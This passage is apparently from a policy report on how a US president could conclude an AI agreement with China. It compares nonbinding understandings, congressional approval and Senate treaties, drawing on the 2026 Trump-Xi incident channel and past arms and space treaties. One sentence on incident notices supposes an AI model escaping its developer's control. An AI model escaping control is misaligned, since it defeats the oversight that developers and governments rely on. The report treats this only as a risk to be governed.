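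A text also qualifies if the chair of either foreign affairs committee, or its senior member from the other party, writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this rule to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people the United States had removed. The administration included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month.

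The act exempts nonbinding instruments from reporting if they rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway called this a major gap in the new rules. When they sued for records, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements. The exemption depends on the authority used, not the subject, and the State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI. But a president who wanted to keep a military AI understanding out of the reports could have the Defense Department conclude it.

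The department gave the same brief, general statement of its legal authority for every nonbinding instrument published through July 2026. It said that Article II lets the president represent the nation abroad, communicate with foreign governments and choose the form that diplomacy takes. A federal appeals court has accepted that this power covers nonbinding commitments to foreign companies, at least when they are consistent with the president's powers at home. The statement is probably sound for a hotline, but it doesn't help Congress judge whether an agency has the power to carry out a more demanding promise.

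The department often reports late. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of 311 unclassified agreements and nonbinding instruments that the department had reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third reached Congress late, as Nixon recounts. One agreement from early November 2024 did not arrive until the end of March 2025. The department also missed its deadline for publishing texts about half the time, and it spread the material over four web pages that could not be searched by country or subject.

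The 311 items include only those the department reported, so the late share doesn't count anything it never sent. Duncan Hollis, a law professor, says compliance has worsened since the review period. The publisher of Lawfare has sued the department over late and missing texts, and on August 31, 2026, a federal judge let most of the case proceed.

The act requires the department to put oral international agreements into writing but has no explicit rule like this for oral nonbinding instruments, another gap that matters for AI.

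### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

On July 21, Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue between the United States and China, according to Asia Times (2026). China's commerce ministry told reporters that the two governments held a first session in September as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel in his meetings with Chinese officials just before the summit. Days later, Xi paid a state visit to Washington, and the two sides announced both the dialogue and the channel.

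Each government published its own version. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages side by side, and they nearly match. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for all AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the new name. It promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and puts the next exchange "in November 2026".

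Both versions describe the incident channel in a single sentence and don't define an incident. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1963 hotline memorandum was far more precise, specifying a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier.

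Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, also wants more detail. It argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in the November AI dialogue") that the channel must not remain a verbal arrangement, and that the November talks should settle which incidents each side reports, how quickly and with what information. On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

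Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said this applied to "any military decisions", but then spoke of not launching a "major military operation" without a human. An AI system that chose the target of a small drone strike by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. On November 28, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans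 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The account doesn't mention the guardrails or the military understanding. It is compatible with what Trump and Bessent described, but it commits China to much less.

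| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | White House statement: next exchange "by November 2026" | Official list of outcomes: next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | One sentence, for "SI incidents" | One sentence, for "AI incidents" |
| "Minimum guardrails", November | Trump in a television interview, without a definition | No mention |
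| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent in a television interview, in two versions | No mention; Xi asks that AI stay under human control |

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next session as due that month. A missed session would have a precedent, since American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden, but no second one before he left office.

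The Case Act may eventually lead to the publication of more text. If the September understandings count as a qualifying instrument, the department should have sent Congress their text in October and should publish it by about late January 2027. But the administration could respond that the leaders reached an oral understanding and that there is no text to send. The two militaries also promised in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it might never appear in the reports because it could fall under the defense exemption.

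### Earlier promises on military AI

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they made a narrower promise, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because it covered one decision that neither leader wanted to delegate to a machine. It had no means of verification, but both governments included it in their public accounts, so either could later quote the other's words. Washington cannot do that with the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions.

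A longer nonbinding text can be much more specific. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, lists practical measures such as legal reviews of weapons, training for their users, and the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China was not among them.

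### Delivering a promise through voluntary commitments at home

The president can give orders to the armed forces but not to AI companies, so a nonbinding promise about the companies' work depends on their cooperation. One way to get that cooperation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

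A president could ask the same companies to report serious incidents and large training runs, and to agree in advance that he may send short notices to Beijing. Their consent would avoid most of the problems with the laws that protect company secrets. He would not have to report this arrangement with the companies under the Case Act, because the act covers nonbinding instruments only with foreign governments and entities, and all six companies are American.

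However, the accord is not legally binding. Developers outside the group have made no commitment, and a member could stop cooperating if a rival moved ahead. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a penalty months later would not give the Chinese government the notice it had expected.

### What the route could do for the sample agreement

Clause 1, on incident notices, suits this route best, and the September channel is already a rough version of it. Each government would want to hear quickly that a model had escaped its developer's control, so each has a reason to maintain the channel. Clause 2, on notice of large training runs, could work as long as the largest developers cooperated and the notices left out technical details. Under clause 3, the two governments could compare test methods, as Bessent expects, and perhaps run the same test on models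 that companies volunteered, but they could not promise to hold back a release.

Clause 4 is different because the president already has the power to control chip exports. A nonbinding promise would leave him free to change his mind. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. A nonbinding promise to keep licensing steady would have given China no legal ground to object.

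For clause 5, the president could invite Chinese experts to visit a data center if its owner agreed, perhaps in return for a visit to one in China. That would let both sides practice inspections, but it would give neither a right to inspect a site it found suspicious. For clause 6, the leaders could announce that they did not intend to allow training runs above a certain size, but American companies could lawfully ignore the announcement.

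### The case for and against

Speed is a large advantage of nonbinding commitments. About two months passed between the first report of a planned dialogue and the announcement of the incident channel. Officials can also revise a nonbinding text quickly, which matters because better training methods can make a technical threshold obsolete. If they set the threshold for notices too high, they can lower it at their next meeting without any legislature's approval.

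Confidentiality can also help. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The two governments signed nothing, but the United States had removed the missiles by the following spring. A government might need similar discretion to admit that hackers had stolen an AI model from one of its companies.

Defenders of nonbinding commitments can add that legal force would do little for some promises. If China ignored an alert sent through an incident channel, no court could make it respond, even under a treaty. Such a channel works because both sides benefit from it, and Senate approval would not change that benefit much.

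This defense works for clause 1 but gets weaker with each clause that requires somebody to give up money or an advantage. A company that gives up a large training run needs to know that its competitors will do the same, and a political promise cannot guarantee that. The president also cannot spend money that Congress has not provided, so a joint testing program would have to fit within existing budgets.

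Vague wording makes the problem worse, because neither side can accuse the other of breaking "minimum guardrails" that nobody has defined. And a government that loses interest can stop scheduling meetings instead of withdrawing.

Critics also object that the route leaves Congress out. Nixon argues that reporting an agreement to Congress is no substitute for getting its consent. She suggests automatically restricting money for any agreement the department reports late, unless Congress votes to waive the restriction. Congress has twice withheld money for unreported agreements until the department sent them.

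Better drafting would prevent some of these failures without making the text binding. For the incident channel, the two governments could define a serious incident, name the office that answers on each side, and set a deadline for the first alert. They could also agree to a monthly test call, so that each side would notice if the other stopped answering.

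## Winning approval from both houses by ordinary legislation

However the agreement is drafted, a president needs Congress to give federal agencies the power to require testing of AI companies' systems, force inspections and cap training. With a congressional-executive agreement, the president can ask for these powers and for approval of the agreement in the same bill.

### Approval before or after the negotiation

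Congress can approve an agreement in advance by passing a law that lets the president conclude agreements on a certain subject, usually within limits. The president then negotiates, signs and brings the agreement into force without another vote. In 1934 Congress authorized Franklin Roosevelt to exchange tariff cuts with other countries in this way. A smaller version of that power lasted until 2021. It let the president cut many tariffs by up to half, and Donald Trump used it for agreements with Japan in 2019 and the European Union in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025).

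When Congress approves an agreement afterwards, the executive branch negotiates and signs it, then sends the text to Congress with a draft bill or a joint resolution, which has the same legal force. Each house refers the bill to committees, which can hold hearings and propose amendments. An AI bill would go to several committees in each house. Export controls, for example, fall to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate, and other committees would want a say on testing and inspections.

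In the House, the majority party's leaders usually control which amendments members can offer, and a simple majority passes the bill. The Senate normally needs 60 votes for cloture, which ends debate, before a simple majority can pass the bill. If the two houses pass different versions, they must agree on a single text before the president can sign it. The president then notifies the other government that the United States accepts the agreement.

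Some laws mix the two methods. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) describes "report-and-wait" laws, which require the president to send Congress a proposed agreement before it can take effect. Some of these laws let the agreement take effect unless Congress passes a law blocking it, while others require Congress to pass a law approving it.

### The dispute over replacing a treaty

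Opponents of an AI agreement would probably argue that the Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to approve it, and that majority votes in both houses are not enough. Lawyers debated this question at length over NAFTA in the 1990s.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove defended the wide use of congressional-executive agreements in a 1995 article, *Is NAFTA Constitutional?* They begin by arguing that the Constitution sets out how the president and the Senate may make treaties but doesn't make this the only way to enter international agreements. They add that Congress may regulate foreign commerce and pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers, which include the president's power to negotiate.

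Ackerman and Golove's remaining premise is that a settlement between the House and the Senate changed the Constitution's meaning without changing its words. Many Americans blamed the Senate's rejection of the League of Nations for helping to bring on the Second World War, and in 1945 the House voted for a constitutional amendment to abolish the two-thirds rule. The amendment went no further, but the Senate accepted majority approval for several important postwar agreements.

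Oona Hathaway argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should use this route for almost all its agreements and reserve treaties for the few subjects on which Congress cannot legislate. She pointed out that this route gives the House a vote, and thought it made agreements harder for a president to leave without Congress. The second advantage looks weaker given the Office of Legal Counsel's view of withdrawal from NAFTA.

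Laurence Tribe replied to Ackerman and Golove that when the Constitution sets out a procedure for using a power, the government must follow it. He also argued that a "treaty" must differ from an "agreement", because the Constitution bars states from making treaties but lets them make agreements with foreign powers if Congress consents. On this view, a significant international commitment is a treaty, whatever the president calls it. The two-thirds rule exists to protect a minority of states from commitments they oppose, and it could not do that if a president could switch to majority votes in both houses whenever he lacked two-thirds of the Senate.

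Tribe's reading of the text is at least as natural as his opponents', but it is hard to reconcile with what the government has done since 1945. In 1954, Congress approved an agreement with Canada on the St. Lawrence Seaway that the Senate had earlier rejected as a treaty, and it later approved membership in the World Trade Organization by majority vote. A court that agreed with Tribe would have to explain what should happen to such agreements and find a workable test for which commitments are significant.

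In his 2001 article *Laws as Treaties?*, John Yoo argues that arms control agreements should not take this route, because a law approving an agreement is still a statute and can cover only what Congress has the power to legislate on. His argument would split clause 6 of the sample agreement. Congress could approve a cap on companies' training runs as a regulation of commerce. If the cap also covered models that the Pentagon trained for its own weapons, Yoo would probably require the Senate to approve that part as a treaty.

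Courts have settled very little of this. A federal trial court upheld NAFTA in 1999, and an appeals court dismissed the case as a political question in 2001. The appeals court referred only to "international commercial agreements such as NAFTA", so a judge might treat an AI agreement with military clauses differently. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and has never decided whether the two procedures are interchangeable. In a 2015 case on another subject, it remarked that easing trade restrictions would require action by "the Senate or the whole Congress".

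The dispute threatens the international commitment more than the domestic rules. If a court held that an AI agreement should have been a treaty, Congress would still have its ordinary power to regulate AI companies. A testing requirement in the same law could survive if Congress had written it to apply even without the agreement.

### The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms

The closest precedent for an AI agreement with a rival is the interim agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. It froze both countries' long-range missile forces on land and on submarines for five years while they negotiated further reductions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I (Interim Agreement)* (2022). The same day, the two leaders signed a treaty with no end date that limited missile defenses. The State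 Department recommended sending that treaty to the Senate and the interim agreement, which was narrower and temporary, to both houses.

The House approved the interim agreement on August 18 by 330 votes to 7. In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the agreement, wanted an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. A newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) reported that Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, which threatened to end the interim agreement depending on what the Soviet Union did.

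On September 14 the Senate adopted his amendment by 56 to 35 and passed the resolution by 88 to 2, according to Voteview, a database of votes in Congress. The House accepted the Senate's text by 308 to 4, and Nixon signed it on September 30. The agreement took effect three days later, when the two governments exchanged notices of acceptance.

Jackson's amendment only gave advice about the next agreement, so it did not change what the United States had promised Moscow. But it made that next agreement harder to defend. Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) argues that Jackson wanted a standard for judging later negotiators, and that he found Jimmy Carter's 1979 arms treaty badly deficient by that standard. A senator could do something similar with AI. Senators would find it hard to vote against an amendment urging the president to preserve America's lead in computing power, and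 China would be unlikely to sign a later agreement that preserved that lead.

The 1972 agreement was easier to approve than an AI agreement would be. The government owned all the missiles, so Congress did not have to write rules for companies or give inspectors access to private property. The agreement's short term also helped, and a president could copy that by first asking for a two-year cap on training. The precedent is weaker now, though, because senators later insisted that Carter submit his agreement as a treaty.

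### Trade promotion authority

Trade agreements affect private companies much more directly, so members of Congress have many reasons to amend them. A foreign government will hold back its best offer if it expects Congress to demand more later. Congress dealt with this problem in the Trade Act of 1974 by creating "fast track", now called trade promotion authority.

Congress sets objectives for the negotiations, and the president has to notify and consult Congress during them. In return, both houses agree to vote on the resulting bill within a fixed time, after limited debate and without amendments, so opponents can't filibuster it in the Senate. White & Case's *House Republicans Introduce Bill to Renew 2015 Trade Promotion Authority Law* explains that Congress can withdraw these protections if the president neglects the objectives or fails to consult.

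Between 1985 and 2020 the United States entered into 16 free trade agreements, and Congress approved all of them under these rules except the one with Jordan. Members of Congress could still get changes before the vote. In December 2019 the United States, Mexico and Canada amended NAFTA's successor, which they had already signed, partly because of pressure from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review*.

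Either house can withdraw the guarantee of a vote, because it can change its own rules at any time. In 2008 George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia against the wishes of the House's Democratic leaders, and the House suspended the deadline for voting on it. Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

Trade promotion authority expired on July 1, 2021. Joe Biden never used it, and it had not been renewed by mid-November 2026, according to *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* (LeClercq, 2026). House Republicans have proposed renewing the 2015 version. Renewal would help with clause 4, on chip exports, if the president presented that clause as a trade agreement, but the 2015 version was not designed for testing AI models or inspecting data centers.

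Presidents have continued to make trade deals without prior authorization from Congress. The Biden administration concluded agreements with Indo-Pacific countries on supply chains, clean energy and corruption without submitting them to Congress. After the administration signed a trade agreement with Taiwan in 2023, Congress passed a law that approved the text but also asserted that the president could not make such agreements binding without congressional authorization.

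In 2025 the Trump administration made tariff deals with Britain and the European Union. The British deal is not legally binding, according to its text, and the European Union said the same of its own. The administration planned more "Agreements on Reciprocal Trade" for 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases President Trump's 2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026). LeClercq, a former US trade official, criticizes the recent deals as rushed and unrealistic, citing one that the administration negotiated with Cambodia in a matter of months.

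These deals are a poor model for the stricter AI clauses. Presidents could make these deals because they already had, or claimed to have, the powers needed to carry them out, but no president has a comparable power to cap training runs.

Congress might also restrict what presidents can do without its approval. In July 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced the *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026*, which would give binding trade agreements no force until Congress approved them by law. The bill defines these as agreements on trade in goods or services that would require the United States "to change or maintain current law". A binding promise on chip exports could easily fit that definition. If the bill passed, a president might no longer be able to base clause 4 on existing export law alone. Trump is unlikely to sign it, since it would also take away much of his power over tariffs.

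### Nuclear cooperation agreements

Congress has approved nuclear energy agreements in advance, under strict conditions. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act generally requires such an agreement before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country. The law sets nine conditions, including that the other country must promise not to use the material for weapons and must get American consent before passing it to anyone else.

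The president sends the proposed agreement to Congress, which has 90 days of continuous session to review it. If the text meets all the conditions, it takes effect after the 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. If the president exempts the agreement from any condition, Congress must pass a resolution in its favor. The law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, supplies the resolution's wording, a single sentence stating that Congress "does or does not" favor the agreement.

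This arrangement strongly favors the president when an agreement meets the conditions. He can veto a resolution against it, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses to block the agreement. But Congress can pass a separate law with its own demands, as it did after the United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985. Congress let that agreement take effect but barred exports until the president certified that China had met several further conditions. No president did so until Bill Clinton in 1998. Congress could delay an AI agreement for years in the same way, by demanding assurances about China that no president could honestly give.

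### A sketch of an AI agreement act

Negotiating aims and expedited votes are useful only if Congress agrees to them before the negotiation ends. Congress would therefore do best to pass two laws. The first would set the aims and voting rules, and could also approve clauses 1 to 4 in advance, as long as the final text met conditions like those for nuclear agreements. Inspections and the cap would cost companies more, so Congress would probably want to see their exact wording before approving them in the second law.

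| Part | First law, before the text is final | Second law, approving inspections and the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating aims | Equal duties for both countries, ways to check compliance, protection of trade secrets | Approval of a text that meets them |
| Expedited votes | Deadlines, limited debate, no amendments | Passage under those rules |
| Agency powers | Compulsory reports, testing before release, tracking of chips | Power to stop training runs above the cap |
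| Inspection rules | Voluntary trial visits | Consent, warrants, escorts and areas closed to inspectors |
| Money | Staff for testing and chip tracking | Several years' money for inspectors and enforcement |
| Withdrawal | Notice to Congress | An automatic end to the cap if either country leaves |

Congress should make its negotiating aims a condition of the faster vote rather than order the president to pursue them. The Office of Legal Counsel contends that Congress cannot dictate the "time, scope, or objectives" of international negotiations, and one federal appeals court refused to enforce a law requiring the secretary of state to negotiate over sea turtles. But the Office accepts that Congress can offer faster votes to a president who follows its aims.

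Wyden's tariff bill contains language that an AI act could use for those votes. If a committee did not act within ten days, the proposal would move forward without it, and senators could not filibuster the motion to take up the proposal. The bill limits House debate to two hours but does not limit Senate debate on the proposal itself. Opponents could still force a cloture vote during that debate, so an AI act should limit it too.

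The legislation would fill gaps in existing law by giving the Commerce Department clear authority to demand reports from developers, test their models and delay releases. It would also specify which information the department may share with China, since the Trade Secrets Act could otherwise prevent the department from sharing it.

Congress would have to decide who sets the cap. A cap fixed by law could soon be out of date. Congress could let the department adjust it, but the Constitution would require Congress to give the department a principle to follow. A permitted range and a stated purpose would probably be enough, especially because the Supreme Court has allowed broader delegation in foreign affairs.

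Congress could model the inspection rules on the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, under which officials seek a warrant if an owner refuses consent. An AI law would also have to specify how export licensing applies to what inspectors see.

One law can approve these promises and provide the means to carry them out because both steps need the same votes. After a treaty vote, Congress still has to pass implementing legislation, which took about 18 months for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law on NAFTA's successor approved the agreement, changed US law and gave the US Trade Representative $90 million to monitor and enforce labor and environmental promises, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Related Agencies* records.

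### Where the bill could fail

No special rules would protect the first law. A committee could decline to vote on it, or opponents could filibuster it in the Senate. Members could also draw it into disputes that have little to do with China, such as whether federal law should override state AI laws. If the two houses did not agree on a text before that Congress ended, supporters would have to start again in the next one.

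The bill might also pass in a form that puts the United States in breach. Congress can't rewrite an international agreement by itself, but it can approve one while giving agencies less power than the agreement requires. For example, the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The convention gives its members no general right to do either.

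An amendment exempting data centers with military customers would similarly weaken clause 5, because the largest American cloud companies all work for the Pentagon. Chinese inspectors might then have few important sites to visit, and Beijing could demand the same exemption for its own companies.

A president can guard against this by having the agreement take effect only after both governments exchange notices of acceptance, as the 1972 arms agreement did. If Congress passed a law that was too weak, the president could withhold the American notice and ask China to change the agreement's text or Congress to strengthen the law.

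## Sending a treaty to the Senate: the record on science, space and technology

A president can instead send the agreement to the Senate as a treaty. The House would still have to vote on implementing legislation for most of the sample agreement's clauses. The Senate has approved more than 1,500 treaties since 1789. Those on science, space and technology have often passed with no votes against, but most of them required much less of American companies than an AI agreement would.

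### From signature to ratification

The president sends the Senate the signed text, with a letter and the State Department's explanation of each article. The treaty then goes to the Foreign Relations Committee, which usually holds hearings. The committee can recommend approval or rejection, send the treaty to the full Senate without a recommendation, or do nothing.

A treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). It goes back to the committee, which must report it again before the Senate can vote. Jimmy Carter's 1979 arms treaty with the Soviet Union stayed in the Senate until October 2000, almost nine years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

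The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee can hold up a treaty for unrelated reasons. Jesse Helms did this for most of 1995 with START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian nuclear weapons, while he argued with the Clinton administration about reorganizing the State Department. The committee then approved START II by 18 votes to 0 and the full Senate by 87 to 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study for the Senate.

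Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader decides when to bring it to the floor. Senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", which gives the Senate's consent and lists any conditions. A simple majority can add a condition, but the resolution itself needs two-thirds. Opponents can filibuster a treaty as they can a bill.

Senators can set conditions on matters outside the treaty. In 1997 they would not let Bill Clinton complete a change to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe until he promised to send them a separate missile defense agreement that some of them wanted to defeat. Opponents of an AI treaty could make similar demands about chip exports or Taiwan.

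If the president accepts the Senate's conditions, he ratifies the treaty by signing a formal document, and the two governments then exchange their documents.

### Ten treaties that the Senate approved

Most of the votes in the table come from the 2001 study and from Voteview. The two sources differ on the Outer Space Treaty. Voteview lists the vote as 88 to 1, while the study and Time's *Foreign Relations* give 88 to 0. Lyndon Johnson also told foreign guests that the Senate's consent had been unanimous.

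| Treaty | Signed | Senate consent | Vote | Years between | What it required of US firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Dec. 1959 | Aug. 1960 | 66–21 | 0.7 | Almost nothing |
| Geneva radio and telecommunication treaties | Dec. 1959 | Sept. 1961 | 66–0 | 1.8 | Use of agreed radio frequencies |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Aug. 1963 | Sept. 1963 | 80–19 | 0.1 | Nothing directly; the government ran the tests |
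| Outer Space Treaty | Jan. 1967 | April 1967 | 88–0 | 0.2 | Government permission and supervision for private activity in space |
| Space liability convention | March 1972 | Oct. 1972 | Approved | 0.5 | Nothing directly; the government pays for damage, and later made launch companies buy insurance |
| Convention against copying sound recordings | Oct. 1971 | Oct. 1973 | 95–0 | 1.9 | No unauthorized copying of foreign records |
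| Space registration convention | Jan. 1975 | June 1976 | 88–0 | 1.4 | Details of launches for a public register |
| Environmental modification convention | May 1977 | Nov. 1979 | 98–0 | 2.5 | Nothing; it banned changing the weather or environment as a weapon |
| WIPO copyright treaties | April 1997 | Oct. 1998 | No roll call | 1.5 | No breaking of digital locks on films, music and software |
| Budapest cybercrime convention | Nov. 2001 | Aug. 2006 | No roll call | 4.7 | Keeping and handing over data for criminal investigations, as US law already required |

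The Antarctic Treaty had the narrowest margin. It banned military bases and froze territorial claims, and some members of Congress wanted the United States to make a claim of its own first. At the opening hearing, several witnesses called the treaty a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, according to *Antarctic Treaty*, a report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive. The committee still approved it unanimously a week later (The Press, 1960).

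On the day of the final vote, Senator Clair Engle moved to postpone the treaty until January 1961. His motion failed 29 to 56, according to Voteview. If those 85 senators had split the same way on the treaty, it would have fallen one vote short of two-thirds. At least eight of the senators who voted for the delay did not vote against the treaty.

The Antarctic Treaty also lets each member's observers enter any other member's stations at any time. By approving it in 1960, the Senate agreed to let Soviet officials inspect American bases, which is a precedent for the foreign inspectors in clause 5 of the sample agreement. But the government owned those bases, and no company had trade secrets there.

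The test ban's negotiators left out underground tests, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. John F. Kennedy still had to win over a divided Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground, maintained its weapons laboratories, stayed ready to resume testing in the atmosphere and improved its ability to detect Soviet tests. The Senate approved the treaty seven weeks after the signing, following almost three weeks of floor debate.

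The two World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) treaties affected companies much more. Film, music and software companies wanted them, but telephone and internet companies feared lawsuits over what their customers copied. Congress settled the dispute in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which banned breaking digital locks and limited internet companies' liability. The Senate consented to the treaties a week before Clinton signed the act. A similar compromise might help with clause 3, on testing before release. Congress could give companies some legal protection for models that passed the tests.

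The Budapest convention, which helps police in different countries obtain electronic evidence from each other, took the longest, although the Bush administration told the Senate that it required no new legislation. Software companies supported the convention, but civil liberties groups objected that it might require American officials to help investigate acts that were legal in the United States.

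### The Moon Agreement

The Senate never had to decide on the Moon Agreement, because no president signed it. The agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1979, describes the moon's resources as the "common heritage of mankind" and calls for its members to set up an international system for mining them when mining is about to become feasible.

The L-5 Society led the opposition to the Moon Treaty. Time's *Moon treaty stirs a storm* reports that the society had about 4,000 members, who hoped to use lunar materials to build a space colony at L5, a point where the gravity of the Earth and the moon would help hold it in place. In 1979 the society hired Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lobbyist who, according to Multinational Monitor (1980), had represented the Kennecott Copper Corporation. Michaud, a historian of the space movement, believes that no citizens' group for space had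 hired a professional lobbyist before. A few weeks before the treaty was due to open for signature, Ratiner warned a House subcommittee against signing it (Ratiner, 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*).

Sheffield (1980), the president of the American Astronautical Society, made the case for private enterprise in *AAS Against Lunar Agreement*. Sheffield argued that under the agreement, only governments and international organizations would be able to develop space, and any country that developed part of the moon would have to give all other countries free access to it.

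The State Department replied that the agreement set no rules for mining and only promised to negotiate some later. It added that "common heritage" meant only what the agreement said it meant, whatever the phrase meant in the law of the sea talks. This was a fair reading of the text, but it did not address the companies' main worry, which was that nobody would invest in a lunar mine without knowing who would own the ore. An AI agreement that let a future technical body set the level of a training cap would create similar uncertainty.

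By March 1980, five members of the Foreign Relations Committee, including its chair, Frank Church, had expressed serious reservations about the Moon Treaty, and no member of Congress had publicly supported it (L5 News, *Moon Treaty Update*, 1980). In July, the State Department's legal adviser told a Senate subcommittee that there was no chance the United States would sign that year (L5 News, *Moon Treaty Hearings*, 1980). Ronald Reagan, who took office in January 1981, did not sign it either. Russia and China have never joined.

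The society published *L5 News* itself, so it had a reason to exaggerate the campaign's success there. Larger organizations, including United Technologies and the Aerospace Industries Association, also opposed parts of the agreement, according to the National Space Society, which the L-5 Society later helped to form. The enthusiasts probably could not have stopped the agreement alone, but their task was easier because hardly anyone in Congress had a reason to defend it.

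### The Biodiversity Convention

The Biodiversity Convention came much closer to approval. It commits countries to protect species and to share the benefits of genetic resources, such as plants that lead to new medicines. George H. W. Bush refused to sign it in 1992, partly because he thought it threatened biotechnology patents. Bill Clinton signed it in June 1993, after companies and environmental groups worked out a statement of how the United States would interpret the patent provisions.

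The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval by 16 votes to 3 in June 1994. Then 35 Republican senators, one more than the number needed to defeat a treaty in a full Senate, asked the majority leader to delay the vote. Farmers, ranchers and property rights groups feared new limits on land use. The majority leader did not call a vote that year, Republicans won control of the Senate in November, and no later Senate has voted on the convention. So the support of the most affected companies was not enough, because other groups believed the convention would harm them.

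### The Artemis Accords

When the United States again wanted international rules for the moon, it used a nonbinding commitment. In April 2020 Donald Trump signed an order rejecting the Moon Agreement and directing the State Department to seek joint statements and arrangements with other countries on the use of space resources. Eight countries signed the Artemis Accords that October, and more than 50 had signed by January 2025.

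The signatories promise to share scientific data, help astronauts in distress and avoid interfering with each other's work. They also declare that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Under its terms, the document is a political commitment that governments cannot register with the United Nations as a treaty.

This form worked because American companies already had what they wanted, a 2015 law that lets US citizens own the resources they extract in space. The accords encourage other governments to accept that ownership, and NASA can write the principles into its contracts. An AI agreement with China would instead limit what companies may do, and it would have to include America's main rival. China and Russia have not signed the accords and are planning their own base on the moon.

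### The newest conventions on AI and cybercrime

The United States has signed one international convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed on the first day. The convention requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts national security. Each government may apply the convention's duties to private companies or deal with companies in some other way, a choice that American negotiators had pushed for.

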